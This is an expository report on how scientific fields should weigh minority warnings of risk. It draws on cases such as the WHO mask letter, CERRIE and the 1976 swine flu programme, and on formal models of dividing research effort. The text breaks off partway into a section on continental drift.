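# When mainstream science should engage small groups that warn of unusual risks

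## What it means to engage a minority warning, and the two ways to go wrong

A minority warning is a small group's claim, against the judgement of most of its field, that some activity, technology or natural process could do serious harm. Scientific fields receive such warnings regularly. Most come to nothing, but a few have turned out to be right after years of deaths from the danger they described. No field can investigate them all, so scientists, funders and regulators have to decide which ones get attention, money and people. Philosophers of science study a similar choice about unpopular theories that don't concern a danger.

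In January 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) received a warning of this kind. The World Health Network's *Open Letter to WHO* (2026) argues that surgical masks protect poorly against airborne infection, and that hospitals relying on them expose patients to "potentially even lethal risk". Its seven authors include a former chief regulatory official at the US workplace safety agency. The letter says a surgical mask cuts exposure by about 40% or less, and a respirator (a closer-fitting mask that has to meet a protection standard) by 80% to 98%. It asks the WHO to recommend respirators as the default for every healthcare encounter, and dismisses community trials of masks and respirators as too flawed to count as contrary evidence. Several dozen specialists endorsed the letter and more than 2,300 people signed it.

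An official who opens this letter could file it, answer it, ask a panel to assess it, pay for a hospital trial, offer the authors seats on a guideline committee, or change the guidance. The authors have since reported that they received no reply to the letter or to a follow-up in February.

In this report, the mainstream of a field means the researchers, journals, funders and advisory bodies whose judgement the field normally treats as its own. A minority programme is a line of research that a small group pursues and most of its field thinks unpromising or mistaken. A risk claim is a claim that some activity, technology or natural process could cause serious harm that the mainstream does not expect. Either can exist without the other, as when people with no research programme make a risk claim.

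These definitions leave open who is right. They also make "mainstream" relative to a field. For example, in 2020 the WHO took its advice on preventing COVID-19 largely from an expert group made up mostly of clinicians. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, they had backgrounds in hospital infections and knew most about problems such as wound care, where droplets and unwashed hands spread infection. Scientists who study airborne particles were outsiders in this field, despite their standing in their own.

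### Believing, pursuing and taking precautions

A field can believe an idea, pursue it, or take precautions in case it is true. Pursuing an idea means working on it, and people have many reasons to do that without believing it. Taking precautions means acting to reduce a possible harm before anyone knows whether the risk is real.

It is consistent to doubt a warning while favouring precautions against the risk and wanting more research on it. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency volume, Hansen and Tickner examined the official reviews of whether mobile phones cause brain tumours. Most reviewers concluded that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use. Many of the same reviewers still advised a precautionary approach and further research, because chronic diseases can take a long time to appear.

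An institution can also accept a warning without calling for precautions. On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne", as *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts. It later convened about 50 experts, who spent two years on the evidence and accepted that such infections do spread through the air. But the WHO did not prescribe what hospitals or governments should do about it, KFF Health News reported. The complaint in the 2026 letter is about this gap between accepting a risk and saying what to do about it.

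A group that asks scientists to investigate its warning needs a weaker case than one that asks them to believe it. If the group asks for precautions, how strong its case must be depends heavily on how burdensome those precautions would be. Much of the bad temper in these disputes comes from people mistaking one request for another.

### Steps of engagement

Engagement is any use of a field's resources on a minority claim, from an hour's reading to a national programme. The steps below are roughly in order of the resources they require.

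The least demanding way to engage is to read the claim and reply, but even this takes time. Scientific American's blog essay *Is how to engage with the crackpot at the scientific meeting an ethical question?* describes a speaker presenting a hopeless solution to a known problem. One listener tries to point out the error in the mathematics, and ten minutes later the speaker is still writing equations while the audience slips out. After a few such episodes, scientists become selective about which claims they answer. The essay calls this sensible for each scientist but raises the concern that, across the profession, a habit of avoiding hopeless ideas can spread to odd ideas with some merit. Some reasons to reply apply even if the claim has no chance of being true. Schleifer McCormick (2023), in *Engaging with "Fringe" Beliefs*, defends "closed-minded engagement", which means talking seriously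 with a believer without being open to changing one's own mind. Tuboly, in *Value of pseudoscience*, wants philosophers to study such beliefs to remedy the harm they do.

Holding a hearing takes slightly more effort and can be just as empty. The aerosol researchers emailed the WHO on 1 April 2020 and presented their evidence to some 40 clinicians by video only two days later. But Lidia Morawska, who presented it, felt rebuffed, according to Medical Brief. Whether a group got a hearing is easy to record, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone weighed the argument.

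The next step is to commission an assessment, such as the WHO's two-year review, and the step after that is to fund tests. *Scientific Dissent*, a 2021 essay by Hook, a public health professor at Berkeley, gives two examples of testing. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, and investigators at the Mayo Clinic tried it on patients and found no benefit. When the electrochemist Martin Fleischmann announced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, many laboratories interrupted their own work to repeat the experiment, and almost all of them failed to reproduce the result.

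A field can also appoint its critics to a review committee. In 2001 the UK environment minister, Michael Meacher, set up a committee known as CERRIE to examine whether the standard models correctly estimate the danger of radioactive material inside the body, and he put people with sharply opposed views on it. Near the end of its two and a half years of meetings, two members decided that the joint report they had agreed to did not give the reasons for their position, and they wrote a long dissent. The other members would not accept it, and the two withdrew their agreement to the joint report. In a foreword to Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman's *CERRIE Minority Report 2004*, Meacher called himself "deeply disappointed" that a separate report had proved necessary.

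COMARE, the government's standing committee on radiation and health, gave the official verdict on CERRIE in its *Ninth Report* (2004). It thought that CERRIE had brought disagreements into the open very well but had failed to produce consensus. Members at the extremes had not changed their positions, and some were reluctant to look at data other than their own. COMARE judged the exercise "neither time nor cost efficient" compared with an earlier, simpler consultation. Half the money came from a health department research budget that had shrunk from about £2 million a year to under £1 million. COMARE was not a wholly neutral judge, since CERRIE was doing part of COMARE's job. The critics did not win the argument, but the process got some of their questions onto the research agenda. COMARE accepted that estimates of internal doses might be uncertain by a factor of about ten, and it asked for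 a review of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

The last step is to change policy. In principle, a field uses the results of each step to decide whether to take the next, but fields sometimes skip steps, and doing so led to the best-known false alarm in public health.

### The two errors and what they cost

A field can ignore a true warning, or it can spend money on a false one and help spread it. Regulators call the first error a false negative and the second a false positive. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the harm that follows from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

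When a harm is already happening, ignoring a true warning about it lets more people die. In the nineteenth century physicians resisted the idea that their unwashed hands carried childbed fever, and women went on dying of it for decades. Usually, though, a true warning is partly heeded. In 1956 and 1958 the Oxford physician Alice Stewart and her colleagues published evidence that X-raying a pregnant woman could give her child cancer. Radiologists cut the number of films per examination almost at once, though they were also worried about genetic damage. Obstetricians asked for fewer X-rays for only ten to twelve years, and by the 1970s they were requesting as many as before the warning, according to *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain*. In *Pre-natal irradiation and childhood malignancy*, Bithell and Stewart (1975) compared 8,513 children who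 had died of cancer with as many healthy ones and put the relative risk at 1.47, meaning that an X-ray before birth raised the risk by about half. The warning was true, but childhood cancer is rare, and they described the added risk as of small clinical significance.

The swine flu programme of 1976 is an example of the opposite error. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, one died, and the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The programme went ahead, and the pandemic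 never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme, after receiving reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare nerve disease called Guillain-Barré syndrome. Hansen and Tickner's figures for federal and state spending and for the 4,100 lawsuits add up to about $225 million.

It was the mainstream that raised this alarm, and the dissenters were the ones counselling patience. The case is useful because the costs are on record. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. On average, acting pays when

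*pL* > *C*.

The 1968 flu pandemic, the milder of the two that officials had in mind, cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, the planned $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. Even at the program's eventual cost, that threshold was only about 6%. I think these numbers support Hansen and Tickner's doubt that the decision was foolish given what officials knew then.

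Nobody knows *p* for a strange claim, which weakens the formula. Worse, a large enough *L* will outweigh any *p* above zero, so a crank who predicts the end of the world would always outrank a careful researcher who predicts a few hundred deaths. Scientists therefore have to make some judgement of the argument itself before they apply the formula.

False warnings can also do harm when no government acts on them. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no association, but British parents had already begun refusing it for their children. The toll can be far higher when a government adopts the false claim. Hook cites an estimate of more than 300,000 avoidable deaths in South Africa, whose leaders had listened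 to scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

### Why stories of vindicated outsiders mislead

People who want a field to listen usually tell stories about outsiders who were right. Relying on these stories is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the point by adding to the usual list of mocked geniuses that people "also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 outsiders challenge their fields and ten are right. If historians write only about the ten, readers learn that experts laughed at people who proved correct but never hear about the other 990.

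Collections of warnings have the same bias. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies contained only warnings that authorities had wrongly ignored. Hansen and Tickner tried to correct this by examining 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, in another third the evidence was unsettled, and only four were clear cases of regulation against a harm that did not exist. They conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, but their count doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They left out alarms that led to no regulation, including the vaccine scare, and they counted a case as a false alarm only if there was high confidence that no harm existed, which is hard to reach. Regulators also act only on warnings that have already survived a good deal of scrutiny, so the count tells us little about how often new,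 unscreened warnings are false.

Hook thinks that most dismissals were sound, including some dismissals of ideas that later proved correct. He uses the biologist Gunther Stent's definition of a premature claim as one that no simple series of logical steps connects to what the field already accepts. Scientists may reasonably set such a claim aside until new evidence supplies the connection. Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that Enrico Fermi might have split the atomic nucleus. She was right, but Hook still defends the initial scepticism. The chemist Michael Polanyi, whose own early work was dismissed in this way, accepted that keeping cranks out of the journals would occasionally mean losing a correct idea.

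Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, thinks too much is lost this way. She defines a fringe theory by its absence from the field's journals, its emphasis on anomalies and the number of scientific norms it defies, rather than by its merit. Tolerating one means, at a minimum, not interfering with people who work on it. She also wants scientists to look for the most charitable version of even a wild idea. One of her cases is the magnetic sense of birds, which naturalists proposed in the nineteenth century and the biologist August Weismann rejected as "absurd". Experimenters failed to find it, nobody could name a mechanism, and the sun and stars seemed to explain navigation well enough. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko, a doctoral student, and his professor Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to shift magnetic north around caged robins, and the birds changed direction.

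The earlier rejection was reasonable by Hook's criteria but held up a discovery for decades by Gradowski's, and both judgments can be true. Gradowski concedes that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, but she argues that this proves little when hardly anyone will test them. Scientists did test Pauling's and Fleischmann's claims, which counts against her argument. But both men were eminent, and an unknown with the same idea might have waited a long time for a test. Her list of successes shows that outsiders are sometimes right, but not how often. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Fringe Theories* concludes more cautiously that intolerance "can even be" harmful to science.

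Her answer on resources is that most fringe researchers fund their own work and that mainstream teams waste plenty on duplicate studies. This works for minimal tolerance, but not for trials, committee seats or new policy, where supporting one claim leaves less for others. The philosopher Philip Kitcher built formal models of how many researchers a field can spare for an idea that is unlikely to succeed, and other philosophers have proposed tests for deciding which dissenters deserve a hearing.

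Polanyi's bargain also looks different when the minority idea is a claim about risk. If biologists take fifty years to consider a theory of bird navigation, they know less than they might have, but if doctors are slow to consider a warning about unwashed hands, the harm falls on patients, who never agreed to the bargain.

The seven cases that follow include warnings that proved right, proved wrong or remain unresolved, as well as unpopular ideas that carried no warning. A selection like this cannot show how often outsiders are right, but it lets readers compare what each field could have known at the time with what it chose to do.

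## How many scientists a field should spare for an unlikely idea

Each scientist in a field can sensibly choose to work on the idea that the evidence favours, but if they all do and that idea is wrong, nobody will be working on the right one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, built an early and influential mathematical model of this problem. He assumed a fixed number of researchers and worked out how to divide them between two rival ideas to give the field the best chance of success. Other philosophers have since built their own models and found serious faults in his.

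### What is best for one scientist and what is best for the field

Kitcher starts with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory, and by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reversed the two figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory when they heard the result. Each chemist would have been rational, but a monarch in charge of the kingdom's chemists would have wanted some of them on each theory, because the evidence was so evenly balanced.

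Kitcher thinks a field can benefit from holdouts even when the evidence strongly favors one side. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, were still trying to save phlogiston. Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist for so long, but having someone try every way to save the old theory did chemistry no harm. Kitcher takes a similar view of the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift when physics seemed to rule it out.

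Kitcher argues that separating belief in a theory from work on it does not solve the puzzle by itself. Everyone could believe the better theory while a few people worked on the other, but a scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false. The reason to work on it is that her colleagues are already working on the better theory, so one more person there would add little.

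### The best split

In Kitcher's model, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule, and they can either take X-ray photographs or guess and build toy models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them, and they never find the structure because only the toy models could have revealed it.

To calculate a better division, Kitcher needs a return function, which gives a method's chance of success for each number of people working on it. The simplest one he uses is

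*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)),

where *n* is the number of people, *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited labour, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to effort. If *k* is 0.05, the first 20 people realise 63% of the method's potential, the next 20 add another 23%, and the 20 after that add less than 9%.

Now suppose the field has *N* people. It puts *n* of them on the stronger method, whose potential is *p*₁, and the rest on the weaker one, whose potential is *p*₂. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both work, so the field's chance of success is the sum of their separate chances. Moving one more person to the stronger method raises its chance by about *kp*₁*e*^(−*kn*) and lowers the other's by about *kp*₂*e*^(−*k*(*N*−*n*)). At the best split these two amounts are equal, because otherwise the field could gain by moving somebody. Setting them equal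 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

If this comes out at *N* or more, everyone should work on the stronger method. Some people should work on the weaker one only if

ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) < *kN*.

A field has more reason to spare scientists for an unlikely idea if the field is large, if adding scientists to the same idea soon stops helping, or if the unlikely idea is not much less likely to be right than its rival.

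Kitcher gives no numbers, but suppose a field has 100 people and *k* is 0.05, with a 60% chance for the leading idea and a 3% chance for the minority idea. The best split is then 80 to 20. Although the minority idea is only a twentieth as promising, 20 people add 1.9 percentage points to its chance, while as the last 20 on the leading idea they would add only 0.7. Compared with putting everyone on the leading idea, the split raises the field's overall chance from 59.6% to 60.8%. The gain is small, so ignoring the minority idea in this example would be a mistake but not a terrible one.

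If the minority idea has a 0.3% chance, the best split is 100 to 0. The ratio of the two chances is then 200, and its logarithm, 5.3, is greater than *kN*, which is 5. A field with fewer than about 60 people should also put nobody on the 3% idea.

Kitcher has a second model for choosing between theories, and it is harder on unlikely ideas. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that each theory is true, and *p* the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. If everyone works on the true theory the field gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one it loses the same amount. If the field divides and the dispute is settled, it gains *u*₂, which is smaller than *u*₁ because some of the labour went to the loser. When there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better if

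*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁.

In a near-tie, which is the case Kitcher had in mind, the right-hand side is close to zero and dividing the field is clearly better. But if the odds are 95 to 5, *pu*₂ has to exceed 0.9*u*₁. Few minority ideas would meet that condition, because a true theory would have to be almost certain to be confirmed, and the divided field would have to do almost as well as one that had backed the true theory from the start.

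### Adding the stakes

Kitcher gives every success the same value. This is reasonable when two methods lead to the same molecule, but a risk claim is different, because confirming it in time could save many lives. The extension below is not in Kitcher's paper. Let a success on the minority idea be worth *v* times as much as a success on the leading one. The algebra is the same as before, with *vp*₂ in place of *p*₂:

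*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln(*vp*₂)) / 2*k*.

The table shows some results for a leading idea with a 60% chance and *k* at 0.05.

| People in the field | Chance of the minority idea | Relative value of its success | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 | 80 to 20 |
| 50 | 3% | 1 | 50 to 0 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1 | 100 to 0 |
| 200 | 0.3% | 1 | 153 to 47 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 10 | 80 to 20 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 100 | 57 to 43 |

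When success on the 0.3% idea is worth ten times as much, 20 people go back to working on it. A field can therefore have good reason to investigate an unlikely warning while ignoring an equally unlikely theory about, say, the age of a rock formation.

The number of scientists to assign grows with the logarithm of the stakes, so each tenfold increase in an idea's value adds 23 people rather than multiplying the number by ten. This reduces the problem of cranks who predict the end of the world, but doesn't remove it. In a field of 100, everyone would have to work on a crank's idea with a 0.3% chance of being right once its value reached about 30,000 times the ordinary value.

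Like Kitcher's model of methods, the extension assigns no value to a negative answer. Twenty people who investigate an unlikely warning will probably find that it is false, and that finding may be very valuable if it spares everyone an expensive precaution.

### Whether ambition can do the dividing

No central planner assigns scientists to projects, so Kitcher asks how they might divide themselves. He suggests that selfish scientists may do this better than high-minded ones. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A scientist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As a method gets crowded, each user's chance falls, and some switch to the other method.

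This works well when the two ideas have similar chances. With 100 people, *k* at 0.05 and chances of 50% and 40%, the best split is 52 to 48, which gives the field an 82.7% chance of success. Prize-seekers settle at 57 to 43, which gives it 82.4%. If everyone chose the stronger idea, the chance would be 49.7%.

But prize-seekers abandon the 3% idea. When all 100 scientists work on the leading idea, each has a chance of about 0.0060 of winning, while one who switched alone to the 3% idea would have a chance of about 0.0015. If a funder put 20 people on it, each would have a chance of less than 0.001 and a strong incentive to return to the leading idea. Kitcher's own result requires that *p*₂ not be too small. For the 0.3% idea, the prize would have to be about 41 times the usual size to attract the first scientist. Large stakes don't necessarily lead to large prizes, since someone who prevents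 a disaster may find it hard to prove that it would have happened.

Kitcher does offer a remedy for projects that need a critical mass. He describes them with an S-shaped return function, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off:

*p*(3*n*² − 2*n*³/*kN*) / *k*²*N*² for *n* below *kN*, and *p* from there on.

Here *k* is the share of the field that a method needs to realise its full potential. Suppose *k* is 20 people out of 100, and the two methods have chances of success of 60% and 20%. Someone who switches alone again has a chance of about 0.0015, compared with 0.0060 for staying, so nobody moves. Yet 20 people moving together would raise the field's chance of success from 60% to 80%. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory head who can take a group along. If five people move at once, each has a chance of 0.0063, slightly better than staying. Others then improve their chances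 by joining them, until the field reaches 75 to 25.

If the weaker method has a 3% chance of working instead of 20%, no group of any size gains by switching to it. A powerful laboratory head can therefore supply the people a promising idea lacks, but a very unlikely idea needs a funder who will pay for the work regardless of anyone's chance of a prize.

In practice, science gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule distributes scientists efficiently when any success after the first brings society little extra benefit. The rule draws more people to the project with the greater potential than a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. Strevens thinks the priority rule's split is closer to the best one. Suppose we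 drop Kitcher's assumption that only one method can work, and instead assume that the two successes are independent and the second is worth nothing. The best split in the 60% and 3% example then moves from 80/20 to 89/11, because some of the people on the minority idea would only have duplicated a success.

So Strevens's defence of the priority rule gives little support to minority programmes. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) he describes a well-functioning system as one in which scientists explore potentially fruitful new ideas and ignore unpromising ones, then examines how it can go wrong. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) argues that his defence relies on strong assumptions about whether other scientists can replicate a winner's findings. Rewarding only the first result makes less sense if first results are often wrong.

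These arguments also assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed both assumptions in a simulation. In it, 500 scientists chose between two projects with equal potential, one of which needed more people to reach that potential. Each scientist could see only the colleagues within a certain distance. When they could see everyone, they divided themselves well between the projects. When each could see little more than a third of the field, most of them chose the easier project, and when each could see less than about an eighth, all of them did. This happened because a scientist who sees few people on the easier project overestimates how much one more would help.

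Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists disagree about how difficult the projects were, while keeping their average belief correct. This put between 1% and 7% of them on the wrong project, and up to nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. With 500 scientists, the misplaced ones were always on the easier project, but with 50, about 17% were wrongly on the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that in a large field the priority rule would make matters worse and might leave nobody on the less likely project.

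### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists choose from a fixed list of projects. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that someone has to invent those projects, and that inventing them draws on the same labour as working on them. If a field assigns everyone to existing theories, it will have no new ones to consider.

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) replaced the list with a landscape that scientists explore. The landscape is a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square stands for one approach to a topic, made up of a question, a technique, a way of analysing the data and some background theory. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The grid is flat except for two hills. The scientists start on the flat ground and cannot see the hills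 from a distance.

Some scientists, the "followers", move to the highest neighbouring square that others have already visited, if it is higher than their own. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. A third group ignores everyone else and tries to climb. Ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, after 80 rounds on average, but ten followers never found both. With 400 scientists, followers explored 17% of the squares on the hills and mavericks explored 90%.

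For a field with a few dissenters, the most interesting result is that adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the explored share from 17% to 28%. The followers contributed to this gain, since the same ten mavericks added 11 percentage points to a group of 400 followers but only 8 to a group of 100. The mavericks left trails that followers could use to reach the hills.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, a field made up entirely of mavericks did best. They conclude that the ideal field has many followers and a few mavericks only by adding an assumption that mavericks cost more. This is plausible, because a maverick cannot borrow equipment and techniques from colleagues. Research in the simulation costs nothing, and every visit to a square reveals whatever truth is there, whereas a real dissenter can spend twenty years on an idea and end up with a false alarm. Weisberg and Muldoon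 warn against drawing quantitative conclusions from such a simple model, and their warning applies particularly to estimates of how many mavericks a field should fund.

Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson re-examined the model in 2015 and found errors, including one in the program. Followers were supposed to move only to a better square, but the code also let them move to an equally good one, so on flat ground they kept circling on old trails. This error explains much of the followers' poor performance. The paper also showed that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that learning from others may not help much on more rugged landscapes. In their view, Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that a field benefits from mixing strategies.

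Johanna Thoma, also in 2015, was more sympathetic to a mixture but thought the original model a poor argument for it. In her version, scientists can see further and move to approaches that are not adjacent to their own. A mixture of explorers and followers then does better than either alone, as long as scientists are flexible enough and know something about work unlike their own. This condition matters for minority programmes because dissenters cannot help the mainstream if it never reads their work, even when they are right.

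Other landscape models suggest that copying can be useful if people do it less eagerly. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopt any solution better than their own outperform groups whose members always adopt the best one available. Always copying the best can trap everyone on a mediocre solution before anyone has explored the alternatives.

### How fast communication can end an inquiry

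A field can also lose a good idea because its members hear each other's results too quickly. Kevin Zollman showed how in papers from 2007 and 2010. In one example, doctors have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that the new drug's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, the doctors each give 1,000 patients the drug they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

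The better drug will cure 501 of 1,000 patients on average, but chance typically moves this figure by about 16 either way, so about 46% of batches will make it look worse than the old drug. If everyone hears about misleading results at once, they may all go back to the old drug, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If each doctor talks only to two neighbours in a circle, some are likely to miss those results and keep testing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to try it again. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups are slower to agree but more often agree on the truth.

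He credits transient diversity, meaning that rival ideas survive long enough for the evidence to decide between them. Doctors with very strong initial opinions can produce the same benefit, since a run of unlucky results won't change their minds. But if doctors have strong opinions and also rarely hear from one another, their disagreement may never end.

Zollman's real-world example, stomach ulcers, is much weaker than it looked, and it is hard to find a better one. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, partly because his stain does not show the relevant species well. Zollman thought this one widely read study had ended research on a bacterial cause, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established. But medical papers from the ten years before it suggest that doctors had already abandoned the idea.

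The advantage of sparse communication also appears only under narrow conditions in the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with different numbers. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the sparse group's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it vanished. Larger groups hardly benefited either. When 100 doctors compared drugs with success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the fully connected group found the better drug 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds, while the sparse group always found it but took 1,977 rounds. Very few people would accept that delay for a gain of less than one percentage point if patients were dying in the meantime.

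A field benefits when its scientists share less with each other only if it has few researchers, little data and a small difference to detect. Some risk claims fit this description, at least at first, because a small group is looking for a rare harm, as Alice Stewart's was with prenatal X-rays. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that scientists also most need each other's data under these conditions. They suggest that fields should instead demand more evidence before dropping an idea, or have some people keep testing it even when it looks unpromising.

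A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in which researchers spend some of their time exploring the option they like less, supports this advice. Sparsely connected groups did better when researchers explored little, but fully connected groups did better once they explored enough. Here too, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the differences faded when one option was clearly superior. Funding some unpopular research thus seems a better policy than keeping scientists ignorant of one another's work.

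Stubbornness is harder to recommend. With drug companies in mind, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in 2015 added an agent who never changes its mind and whose results lean towards its preferred answer. One such agent can keep everyone else from ever settling on the truth. Better connections among the honest researchers help, because they supply more good data to set against the bad. So does letting researchers learn whom to trust, by giving less weight to colleagues whose results don't match their own. This second remedy is risky for minority programmes, since an honest dissenter's results also differ from everyone else's. Zollman's holdouts are useful because they report what they find and eventually give in to the evidence.

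*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) drops the assumption, shared by all these models, that scientists agree about what would count as success. Each of its 30 simulated scientists improves an approach one component at a time and can copy other people's, but they may score the same approach differently. When scientists with different standards told everyone about every approach they had tried, including those they had rejected, they ended up more satisfied than scientists who all shared one standard. Disagreeing about roughly 30% of the items they scored was enough to produce this benefit. One scientist may need an approach that another has discarded, and won't hear about it if people report only their favourites.

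This is a good argument for publishing failed and abandoned work, including a minority's. It doesn't show that diverse standards help a field find out whether a danger is real, because Michelini and Osorio measure success by how well each scientist's approach meets that scientist's own standards. A group can do very well by that measure without agreeing on anything, but people who disagree about whether a technology will kill them need a common answer.

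### Where the chance of success comes from

None of these models includes a way to estimate *p*₂, the chance that the minority idea will succeed. In the example with 100 people, a tenfold change in *p*₂ moves 23 people, the same as a tenfold change in the stakes. The field should spare 20 people if it puts the chance at 3%, and none if it puts it at 0.3%. For a strange new claim, hardly anyone could justify choosing one of these figures over the other. The value of *k* is just as uncertain. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.05, a hundredth researcher on the leading idea would still be useful, so the 3% idea would get nobody.

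Past success rates are of limited help in estimating a new project's chances, because each project happens only once. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that a project has an objective chance of success. They argue that phlogiston chemists could never have succeeded and that those who thought DNA carries heredity could not have been wrong, so any probability between zero and one only reflects what scientists are willing to bet. Scientists may agree that one project is more promising than another and still disagree widely about how much more. Their agreement is enough to decide which project should get most of the people, but not whether the other should get twenty or none.

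Pesonen's *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* notes that nobody has fitted the current models to data or used data to validate them. Testing them against real fields might at least show which settings are realistic. Pesonen thinks the models are better at suggesting how a field might go wrong than at predicting what a reform would do.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, try to say what makes an idea promising enough to pursue. They develop the philosopher Charles Peirce's suggestion that scientists should weigh an idea's likely benefits against the resources needed to work on it. For a minority warning, this means judging the evidence, the proposed mechanism and the resources a decisive test would need. Scientists have to do this before they can put any figure into Kitcher's formula, and the people best placed to do it are often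 the mainstream researchers whose judgement the minority disputes.

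## Continental drift

In the 1920s most geologists rejected the strange new idea that the continents once formed a single landmass and have since drifted thousands of kilometres apart. Some thought nobody should work on it. They were wrong about the continents, but it is harder to say whether they should have known better, because much of what the idea's main advocate told them was also wrong.

### Wegener's proposal

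Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, presented the idea of continental drift at a geologists' meeting in Frankfurt in January 1912. He was 31 and had been reading geology seriously for about four months. Others had suggested the idea before him. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) traces it to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and flood had torn America away from Europe and Africa. But Wegener was the first to argue for it in detail.

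Wegener was challenging two established theories, which Šešelja describes in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*. Contractionists thought the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its crust wrinkled into mountains and sometimes collapsed, turning land into sea. Permanentists thought continents and oceans had stayed where they were since the Earth first cooled. Both theories had problems. Physicists had found heat-producing radioactive materials throughout the crust, so the Earth might not be cooling at all. Surveyors also had good evidence for isostasy, the principle that light continental rock floats on denser material, as an iceberg floats in the sea. If so, a continent could not sink to the ocean floor.

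Wegener's evidence came from several fields. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together. Similar animals and fossils turn up on both sides of oceans, including earthworms and snails that could hardly have crossed the water. Contractionists explained this with land bridges that had later sunk, but isostasy seemed to rule out such sinking. Permanentists had no good explanation. Layers of rock also match across the Atlantic, and coal fields in Pennsylvania seem to continue in France and Belgium.

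Wegener's best evidence was perhaps from ancient climates. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, while geologists knew of almost no ice elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. This pattern is hard to explain if the continents have never moved. When Wegener put the continents back together, the ice sheets fitted into one area around a pole near southern Africa, no larger than the area ice covered in the most recent ice age.

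### Where his case was weak

Wegener suggested two forces that might move continents: a force from the Earth's rotation that pushes them towards the equator, and the tidal pull of the sun and moon. Both exist, but moving a continent would have taken a force nearly a million times stronger. He also had to explain how continents could plough through the ocean floor without crumbling. In 1912 he relied on laboratory results suggesting that continental rock melts at 200 to 300 degrees higher than the rock beneath the oceans, which would make the ocean floor comparatively soft. By 1929 geologists knew that most continental rock melts at the lower of the two temperatures.

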